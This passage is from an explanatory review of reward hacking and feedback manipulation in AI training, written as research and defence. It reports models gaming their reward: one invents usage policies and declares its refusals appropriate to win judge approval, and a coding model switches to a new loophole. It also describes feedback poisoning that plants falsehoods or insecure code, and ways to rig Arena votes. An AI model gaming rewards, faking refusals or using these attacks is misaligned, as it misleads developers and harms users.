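| Ordinary: gives the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% |
| Master: does the same with messages that are hard to classify | 29% | 11% |
| Lazy: labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% |
| Safe: marks everything safe | 21% | 10% |
| Unsafe: marks everything unsafe | 22% | 10% |
| Gaslight: sends only hard unsafe messages and marks them safe | 21% | 28% |

Guessing would give an error of 50 per cent, and training on helpers alone gave 4 per cent.

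A user's record over many messages is more informative than a single label because the model that checks the labels also makes mistakes. Suppose the model is right 75 per cent of the time. It then disagrees with a helper, who labels every message correctly, on 25 per cent of messages, and with an ordinary troll, who mislabels 80 per cent of them, on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65 per cent. Rejecting every label the model disagrees with would remove 65 per cent of the troll's labels but also a quarter of the helper's. Flagging users who disagree with the model on at least five of ten messages would catch 91 per cent of trolls and only 8 per cent of helpers.

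Dropping whole users, with no other filtering, worked less well against ordinary trolls. The error was 23 per cent, partly because these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly and the method discarded those labels too. Filtering individual labels without considering who gave them produced an error of 19 per cent. Ju and colleagues had created the false labels themselves, so they could also remove exactly those, which reduced the error to 8 per cent.

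Against the gaslight trolls, all five filtering methods increased the error, from 21 per cent with standard training to between 28 and 38 per cent. Helpers in this experiment sent only ordinary messages, so the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the difficult unsafe kind. A model trained on such data learns from the trolls to classify those messages as safe, so its predictions agree with the trolls' labels and give no reason to filter them out. When the filter checked labels one at a time, only 29 per cent of those it flagged came from trolls.

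That explanation is incomplete, because the method that removed users entirely had the highest error in this setting, even though it flagged no helpers and found 63 per cent of the trolls' messages. Ju and colleagues suspect that the lopsided labels are part of the problem. They consider gaslighting a realistic threat but did not solve it.

They also looked at conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot in the United States. Paid workers judged 31 per cent of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42 per cent of those (about 13 per cent of all messages) to be rude or inappropriate. Three workers then labelled each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. An existing safety classifier was better at finding the bad messages when it also used other messages from the same person.

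This supports the idea that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. It doesn't show how well the filters would protect a chatbot in training, because these users hadn't labelled anything and the test only measured how well the classifier recognised bad messages. Trolls may also behave differently elsewhere; Ju and colleagues contrast Tay with Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot.

### False claims from a few hundred ratings

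Trolls who mislabel everything do general damage, but a user can also use ratings to spread a particular falsehood. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised April 2026) studies an attacker with one ordinary account, who can write prompts and rate the replies but can't choose what the model writes. If the company later trains on these ratings, a falsehood that one user rewarded could reach everyone who uses the model.

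They simulated this with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 ratings, 10 per cent of them from the attacker. One falsehood was that an imaginary animal existed. The model chose the false statement over the true one in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions before training and 65 per cent afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34 to 81 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the attack.

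Adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 ratings from the attacker and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. Kearns and Li's learner could tolerate such a small share of hostile examples, but their guarantee concerns the average error over all cases. Hardly anyone else rates answers about the attacker's chosen subject, so nearly all the ratings on that subject are hostile, however many people rate answers on other subjects. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's ratings, like shared errors in a model's own votes, all push the model the same way, while the honest ones mostly push it in unrelated directions.

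The attack was far weaker when the model answered in its own words, as a chatbot does. With up to 5,000 ratings, up to 40 per cent of them from the attacker, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, false claims appeared in 16 per cent of answers. A real company would probably notice an attacker who supplied half its feedback.

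Insecure code was the worrying exception. When only 200 of the 2,000 ratings were hostile, the model left out a standard security check in 60 per cent of its answers to open-ended programming questions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to change which of its existing habits a model prefers than to make it believe something new.

These results come from a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimisation, the reported effect was much smaller, at 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on open ones, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. They couldn't test commercial chatbots, whose makers may filter ratings or limit how many each account contributes. The experiment shows that one account's feedback can be enough to change a model's answers without such protections. A company that trains on unfiltered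 ratings should worry most about subjects that few honest users rate.

### Rigging a public ranking

Voters on Arena can identify and vote for their favourite model even though the site hides the models' names, because they choose the prompts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that, with a well-chosen prompt, a simple classifier that counted the words in a reply could tell whether it came from a particular model with more than 95 per cent accuracy for most of the 22 models tested. Asking a model for its name often worked too, but the site already discarded votes where the reply revealed it.

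Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack using 1.7 million past votes. The attacker starts conversations, votes for one model whenever it seems to be present, and otherwise doesn't vote.

| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs many more conversations than votes because the site picks the models. With 129 models and two in each conversation, a given model turns up about once in 65 conversations. Models near the bottom of the ranking had fewer votes, so their positions were easier to change.

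*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker can raise a model's ranking by voting in conversations where that model doesn't appear. Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes together, so each vote can affect models that weren't in the conversation. If the attacker's model is fifth, a vote against the fourth-placed model helps it. A vote for a model it has often beaten also helps, because those past wins then count for more.

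An attacker who recognised every model and rigged 20,000 votes this way raised the favoured model by about ten places on average, compared with four places for an attacker who voted only when that model appeared. The first method still raised the favoured model by five or six places when it never appeared. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. But they count every conversation as a vote, so their numbers correspond to the last column of the table, not the middle one.

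A more realistic simulation had 25 models, about 23,000 past votes, imperfect recognition and honest people voting at the same time. The average gain fell to between three and five places, depending on whether the attacker could see the past votes or only the published scores.

Both teams warned the site's operators in 2024 and ran their attacks only on copies of the data. The operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to rig the real ranking. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attacker who voted carefully enough would leave little evidence.

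### Private tests by the companies themselves

A company can also improve its rank without dishonest votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, then publish the score of the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had ten over the first three months of the year, and university laboratories had none.

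Publishing only the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, for the same reason that the winner of a trial among fifty chatbots disappoints after launch. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model in Arena twice, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. The margins of error overlapped, and by Arena's formula a 17-point lead means that voters should prefer the leader only about 52 times in 100. Even so, four other models ranked between the two copies, so a small bias in a score can move a model several places.

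The size of the bias is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation had nothing to do with real voting, because its result depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the scores varied. By LMArena's own analysis, a company gains about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

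The experiment with identical copies allows a rough check of how much luck can add to a score. Its margins of error, about 21 points either way, imply a standard error of about 11 points if they are the usual 95 per cent intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about two standard errors, or 21 points, too high. More votes per copy would reduce this, so luck alone could plausibly explain LMArena's figure, but not a hundred points.

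Besides benefiting from luck, a company that tests several versions can learn which one scores better. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine other models in between. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is fair if "best" means best for users in general, but a company can also use the tests to find the version that most appeals to Arena's voters. In a statement about Llama 4, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was customised for human preference.

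Companies that test more also collect more of the site's conversations, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In their experiment, training on a mixture that was 70 per cent Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a benchmark built from Arena questions. LMArena objects that this benchmark has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so it can't show what would happen with real voters. It also says that its rules on testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the ranking and several of Singh's team work for Cohere, which competes in it.

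They recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. The site adopted neither proposal. Its policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (Arena, 2026), still lets companies test several versions anonymously, withdraw them, and receive the results privately. Arena now marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. An earlier LMArena policy required this only for models from companies that had tested more than ten versions at once.

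Collecting new votes removes the part of a score that came from luck, but not the advantage of having chosen the version that Arena's voters like best, because the new voters probably have similar tastes.

The site also has more money at stake than when it was a university project. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. The customers include AI developers, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's latest funding. Arena earns money from some of the companies it ranks. This doesn't show that it favours them, but it could lose revenue if it adopted a rule that annoyed large customers, such as publishing every private score.

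### Making abuse expensive

Huang and colleagues doubt that any defence could stop an attacker rich enough to hire large numbers of real people. They ask instead how much a defence adds to the bill:

cost of attack = (N / m) × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of the classifier

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, and m is the number each account can perform before the site blocks it. Without defences, the attacker needs only one account and actions are practically free, so the attacker pays only for the classifier, which Huang and colleagues priced at $440.

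Suppose the site allows 100 conversations per account and a fake account costs 50 cents. The 206,000 conversations that took a model from fifth place to first would then need 2,060 accounts, adding $1,030 to the cost of the attack. Requiring a phone number would make each account more expensive, and a stricter limit would mean the attacker needs more accounts. These measures would barely inconvenience honest users, because most of them already have a phone and few want to hold 100 conversations. But some might behave differently once they have to log in.

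When Huang and colleagues reported the problem, Arena already had bot protection, limits on use and some detection of suspicious voters. It agreed to add logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

Rejecting prompts that someone has used before looks even more effective. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to spend $2.20 on a new classifier for each new prompt, or about $450,000 for the same attack. But Min and colleagues' classifier identified models from their answers to prompts that weren't in its training data, so an attacker might avoid most of that cost.

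Anomaly detection looks for voters whose choices are improbable. Huang and colleagues' version calculates how likely an honest user would be to cast a given series of votes, and flags the voter if that series is less likely than 99 per cent of those cast by simulated honest users. By design, this also flags about one honest voter in a hundred, or about 10,000 on a site with a million honest voters.

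An attacker can get round the test by following the published ranking in every vote that doesn't matter to the attack. Huang and colleagues propose publishing slightly wrong scores so that anyone who copies them stands out, but this makes the public ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues found that mixing in about 20 per cent normal votes cut the detection rate for one of their attacks to 20 per cent, while the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its effect.

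Another defence was to discard surprising votes, whoever cast them. At its strictest setting, the filter ignored any vote against a model that had more than a 70 per cent chance of winning. The attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten without the filter. The filter also distorts the results of honest voting. If one model really beats another 75 per cent of the time, discarding its losses makes it appear to win every time.

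Ju and colleagues' results suggest that a reputation built over many ratings is harder to fake, but an attacker can still earn one. Under the rule that flags anyone with five or more disagreements in ten, a troll who lies about one message in ten would disagree with the checking model 30 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent of such trolls would escape. The rule still helps, because such a troll has to give nine honest ratings for every lie. It is weakest where a few lies are enough to change the result, as in a close ranking or on a subject that nobody else rates. Comparing accounts doesn't solve this, since fake accounts that copy each other can look like the most reliable raters.

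Community Notes, on the social network X, relies on agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X has published the formula that decides which notes the public sees. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

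The program infers people's viewpoints from the ratings alone, by looking for people who tend to like the same notes. It attributes as much of a note's approval as it can to viewpoint and counts only the rest as helpfulness. In the published version, X shows a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40.

Suppose 900 raters belong to one camp and 100 to another. Note A is liked by 90 per cent of the large camp and 10 per cent of the small one, while note B is liked by 70 per cent of each. By a simple average, A wins with 82 per cent to B's 70. If the scoring method attributes the gap between the camps to viewpoint, each note's score is roughly the midpoint of the two approval rates, and B wins with 70 per cent to A's 50. If 1,000 fake accounts joined the large camp and all praised A, A's average would rise to 91 per cent but its midpoint only to 53.

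Blocking a note is much easier. If 100 fake accounts pose as members of the small camp and reject B, B's average falls only from 70 to 64 per cent, but its midpoint drops to 53, the same as A's. The attacker must first give each account a convincing history. X has required contributors to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, which makes such accounts harder to get.

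The method would be difficult to apply to a chatbot's ratings because it needs many people to rate the same note, and usually only one user sees a given reply. A developer could show a sample of replies to a large panel, but the panel would catch only the faults that people disagree about. Both camps may enjoy flattery equally, in which case a flattering reply would score as well as note B.

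## Limiting how far a doubtful score is trusted

Even if a developer removed every dishonest rating, sincere users would still reward flattery. A developer with nothing better than these users' ratings can keep the score but limit its influence on the chatbot. Every method of doing this relies on an assumption about the score's errors, for example that they are rare or happen mostly in unfamiliar situations.

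### KL penalties and early stopping

The most common limit is the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, which reduces the reward for replies that the reference model would rarely give. It works best if the reward model is accurate on ordinary replies and makes its worst mistakes on unusual ones.

A KL penalty assumes that bad behaviour looks different from normal behaviour. That is true of a 2,000-word answer to a simple question, but not of a friendly goodbye. When Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. A policy could make that change with a KL divergence of less than 0.02. With β, the penalty's weight, at 0.1, the penalty would be less than 0.002 points of reward, so a bad habit that resembles normal behaviour can spread with almost no penalty.

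Gao and colleagues compared penalties of different strengths in their experiments with a gold model. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to the starting model, which had the same effect as stopping the training early. They warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

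The difficulty with early stopping is knowing when to stop. Wahi points out that true reward can start to fall while the proxy is still rising, as it did in the example with one exploit in 1,000 answers. A developer therefore needs evidence of quality that is not used in training, such as a set of careful human judgements.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. It also notes that some recent large training runs succeeded without one. Another option is to penalise large gradients, which favours parameter settings around which the reward changes slowly. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this generally worked better than a KL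 penalty on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and the advantage was greater when the reward model was weak.

### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one larger than t eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in t.

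Suppose the reference model gives a reply that scores at least t with probability 1/t³. Replies scoring 1,000 or more are then one in a billion. A policy that gives such a reply 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10. If p₀ is the old probability of these replies and p the new one, the KL divergence is roughly

p × ln(p / p₀) = 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) = 0.16

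| Score of the rare reply | How often the policy gives it | Gain in average score | KL divergence if the tail is 1/t³ | KL divergence if the tail is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.16 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.0025 | 10.0 |

When the score's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain in score with less and less divergence from the reference model by using rarer replies with larger errors. A stronger penalty on divergence doesn't prevent this. Nearly all the policy's replies stay the same as the reference model's, so users are no better off.

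Kwa and colleagues also proved that a developer can raise true value as far as they like by relaxing the penalty, provided that true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The result may not hold if the errors depend on true value. In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad replies perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling replies, however hard the developer optimises.

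To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One gave 16,000 replies from a Llama model scores that looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, and the highest they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing that sequence 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, for a KL divergence of 13. A better search might still find a sequence that inflates the score more.

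If reward models are generally light-tailed, something else must explain why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments were not independent of true value. They also point out that training may never find the harmful policies described in their proof.

The example with one exploit in 1,000 shows the same weakness on a small scale. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β at 1, an exploit that scores 10 is weighted by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Exploits then make up 89 per cent of the policy's answers, and the expected true value is −4.34. A stronger penalty helps, but the best setting, a β of about 3, gives an expected true value of only 0.20, compared with 1.27 from picking the top-scoring answer out of 40.

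Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a remedy. Capping every score at 4 in this example, with β still at 1, cuts exploits to 2 per cent of answers and raises the expected true value to 0.83. But bounds can also introduce errors. For example, a floor on a trading program's reward can remove the incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

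Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit that doesn't depend on how large the errors are. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her method, the quantiliser, which starts from a base distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with common actions more likely to be picked than rare ones.

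If q is 10 per cent, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm can't exceed ten times the ordinary level, however inaccurate the score is. In general the limit is 1/q. Taylor proved that quantilisers achieve the highest expected score of any method with this guarantee.

In the exploit example, the base distribution is the chatbot's usual answers. Exploits are 0.1 per cent of these and always rank in the top tenth, so a 10 per cent quantiliser picks one 1 per cent of the time. The ordinary answers in the top tenth have an average true value of 1.24, which gives

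0.99 × 1.24 + 0.01 × (−5) = 1.18

| q | Chance of an exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.18 |
| 3% | 3.3% | 1.39 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.22 |
| 0.2% | 50% | −1.31 |

These numbers would be the same if the exploit scored 10 million instead of 10, because only its rank matters. The developer still has to choose q without knowing how common exploits are.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If a tenth of a chatbot's ordinary replies are flattering and users always rate those highest, a 10 per cent quantiliser produces only flattery. MIRI also notes that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Each decision can multiply the probability of a harmful choice by 1/q, so with q at 10 per cent, a disaster that requires three particular choices in a row can become 1,000 times as likely. The blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantiliser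 is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it takes a lot of computation. Picking from the top 1 per cent requires about 100 samples per reply.

Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to their robot, whose reward readings may be false. Take the case of a hundred rooms, two of them corrupt, in which a careful Bayesian learner could lose 0.99 per step. The robot now visits every room and settles in one chosen at random from those that read at least δ. Everitt and colleagues assume that high rewards are common enough for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the rooms to qualify. With δ at 0.86, that means at least 14 rooms. At worst two of them are worthless, so the robot can expect at least 0.86 × 12/14 = 0.74 per step. If k of n rooms are corrupt, the best choice of δ limits the expected loss per step to

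1 − (1 − √(k/n))²

which is 0.26 in this case and 0.06 if only one room in 1,000 is corrupt.

One test of quantilisers used a grid of 25 squares, including a false square that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. An ordinary learner spent nearly all its time on that square and earned a true reward of about 0.01 per step. When the grid had four good squares, each worth 0.9, quantilisers earned between 0.67 and 0.77 on average. With only one good square, they earned between 0.05 and 0.38, because the false square then made up a large share of the high-scoring options.

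*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n sampling, which also doesn't always pick the top-scoring reply. It generates n replies and is more likely to pick those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model proposed 75 movements at a time, and a second simulation scored each one for progress and safety. The researchers had deliberately added errors to this second simulation.

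Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. When the scoring simulation exaggerated the arm's response to commands, always taking the top-scoring movement raised this to 47.8 per cent, and soft selection raised it to 52.2 per cent. When the added error was noise in object positions, soft selection did only about one percentage point better than always taking the top-scoring movement. The best degree of softness depended on the type of error, which a developer may not know.

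### Treating the written reward as evidence

These methods all use the score as it stands. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

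In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward doesn't penalize it. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight into lava.

Let w̃ be the reward Alice wrote and M̃ the environment she had in mind. For each reward w that she might really want, the robot calculates

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β · V(w)) / Z(w)

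P(w) is the probability the robot gave to w beforehand. V(w) is how good the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃ would be if w were the true reward. β is higher for a more skilful designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written, so a w that gives all behaviour a high reward gains no advantage.

Suppose a square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10, and the robot considers these values equally likely. Alice's training map has no lava, so the robot's behaviour on it scores the same under all three, and they remain equally likely. The robot learns more about grass. Suppose Alice could have written a reward that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and the path she prefers is worth one point more to her. With β at 3, she would choose the reward that matches her preference 95 per cent of the time. If the robot initially considered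 both preferences equally likely, then seeing her choose the dirt reward makes it 95 per cent sure that she prefers dirt.

The robot also has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a detour is worth 8 points, and a direct route is worth 10 plus the value of one square of lava. That value is uncertain, averaging 0 but possibly as low as −10. A robot that maximised the average would take the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot compares the worst cases, 0 for the direct route and 8 for the detour, and takes the detour.

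In simple tests, where the robot could recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain, it avoided lava reliably. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the robot relied on those labels in its reasoning.

A robot this cautious also avoids good things that its designer didn't foresee, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about unfamiliar cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the designer answer a series of questions that compare possible rewards.

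The method assumes that the written reward works well in the situations the designer had in mind. This assumption is doubtful for a chatbot trained on user ratings, because users reward flattery even in ordinary conversations. The formula also treats the designer's mistakes as random, so it would not correct for a company's consistent overvaluing of user approval.

### Using several reward models

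A less demanding way to represent uncertainty is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on different data or from different random starting points. The developer can use the lowest score any model gives a reply, or subtract a penalty from the score when the models disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty to answers whose scores are uncertain, but this does not help when a score is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low.

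Suppose three scorers each overrate a different one in 1,000 answers and correctly give the other two's exploits a low score. If the developer uses the lowest of the three scores, no exploit will be chosen. If instead one exploit in ten gets a high score from all three, then one answer in 10,000 is an exploit that the lowest score misses, and choosing among 10,000 answers is about as risky as choosing among 1,000 was with a single scorer. If the scorers share all their errors, as they might after learning from the same thumbs-up ratings, using the lowest score gives no protection.

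The same exploit can work on quite different judge models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score well with a judge based on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The trained model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declare its refusal appropriate. This won favourable verdicts from the judge and from gpt-oss-120b, the larger OpenAI model whose verdicts the judge had learned to imitate. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the model won about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

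An ensemble of those three judges would have approved the fake refusals. The judges were not fully independent, since one had learned from another and two came from the same company, but a developer building an ensemble from available models could easily choose a similar set. The researchers trained without a KL penalty because they had not found that it improved results.

### Constraints in place of weights

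Meta combined hearts, helpfulness and safety in a weighted sum, so enough extra hearts could outweigh a loss of safety. A constraint prevents this by setting a minimum score on one measure that high scores on the others can't make up for. In the example where a small change in weight favours flattery, the flattering reply scored only 1 on the main reward but won once the weight on thumbs-up reached 0.4. If the developer rejected every reply that scored below 1.5 on the main reward, the flattering reply would lose however many thumbs-up it got.

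Wahi argues that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty can. This requires the developer to know what to forbid and be able to detect it. The coding model that switched to a third loophole after researchers closed two others shows how incomplete a list of forbidden exploits can be.

Khattar and colleagues tested a constraint on their robot's choices. Under the weighted sum, the robot sometimes made a movement that the scoring simulation had predicted would be unsafe, because the progress score outweighed the safety penalty. The constrained version discarded all movements predicted to be unsafe and chose the one with the best progress score from the rest.

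The constraint removed the movements that the simulation predicted to be unsafe, but not those it wrongly predicted to be safe. When the simulation's object positions were noisy, the constrained version chose an unsafe movement in 95 recorded situations when it had five candidates, and in 161 when it had 75. A larger pool more often contained a movement that looked safe in the simulation and scored well but broke a safety rule. No constraint based on the same predictions could have excluded those movements.

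### Repairing the score with a few comparisons

A developer can also correct the score where it does the most harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, from October 2025, describes how to do this using human comparisons. One of its test cases is a fleet of self-driving cars on a simulated motorway. The designers reward average speed because they want traffic to flow well, but the cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody else can join.

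The method repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask a person to compare what this policy does with what a reference policy does, such as one that imitates human drivers.
3. Fit a correction to the comparisons and add it to the original reward.

Suppose the reward gives 80 points to blocking the slip road and 70 to normal driving, but the person prefers normal driving. The correction could lower the score for blocking or raise the score for normal driving. The method favours lowering the score for blocking, because reward hacking usually involves behaviour whose score is too high. Raising the score of the reference policy would also reward any mistakes that policy makes. Where the original reward already matches the person's preferences, the method is designed to leave it unchanged.

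The researchers tested the new method on the motorway, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a toy world in which a robot waters tomatoes. They compared it with other ways of repairing a reward and with methods that learned a reward from scratch, including one that used an ensemble to decide which comparisons to request. After two rounds of corrections, the new method was well ahead of all the others in three environments and matched the best on the motorway. It always did better than the reference policy, and it still did well when the reference policy was random.

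These results come from only three training runs per method in each environment. The researchers generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some random error, rather than collecting them from people, so the tests don't show what would happen if people shared a bias. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, so a repaired reward may still need a limit on optimisation.

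In 2026, Khattar and colleagues tried a simpler repair, using accurate simulations to choose new weights for the robot's safety and progress scores. When the scoring simulation exaggerated the arm's response, the new weights raised safe completion from 70 to 86 per cent on one group of tasks near simulated human hands, but only from 52.3 to 53.9 per cent across 57 tasks. When the simulation understated the arm's response, the new weights reduced safe completion and increased violations. The weights affect how much a predicted collision counts, so they can't help when the simulation fails to predict one.

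## Rubrics, AI judges, checkable tasks and search without an objective

Changing the weights in a score can't add information the score never contained. A developer may do better with a different source of training signal, such as a written checklist, a debate between two models, or a task that a program can check. Developers can even search for good behaviour without rewarding progress towards the goal.

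### From principles to checklists

Written principles are more explicit than a thumbs-up, which doesn't record what the user liked. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two replies by applying a principle from a short list, then trained a reward model on its choices. They used the same list for every prompt, so the principles had to be general.

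A rubric is a checklist for one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from a reference answer to each. For a parent who writes "My baby has a fever", a short rubric with their labels and weights might look like this:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
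|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | Essential | 1.0 |
| Asks how old the baby is | Important | 0.7 |
| Suggests offering fluids | Optional | 0.3 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A judge model reads the chatbot's reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 when it doesn't,

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

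A reply that does everything except ask the baby's age scores 2.2/2.9 = 0.76. A maths problem with a known answer is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, which left the judge to balance the criteria. This worked better overall than the weighted sum. In one experiment, they trained models on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others.

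| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's mark using an AI-written rubric | 32.0% |
| The same, with the rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge's mark using a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Models could therefore write useful rubrics if they had a good answer to work from. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

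In the main comparison, however, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would have scored well in the test too. Rubric training also helped on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, but its best relative gain over training on marks given without a rubric was 7 per cent on GPQA, compared with 31 per cent on HealthBench.

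### How models game a checklist

A later experiment used the same small judge, GPT-4o-mini, and compared it with the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with one of the two as judge. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models from different companies recheck the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met.

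With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With gpt-oss-120b as judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising almost to the end of training, but the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

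The judges made three ordinary kinds of mistake. In 36 per cent of the mistakes, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted a reply that met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the reply had only implied or left unsupported, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the right one. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

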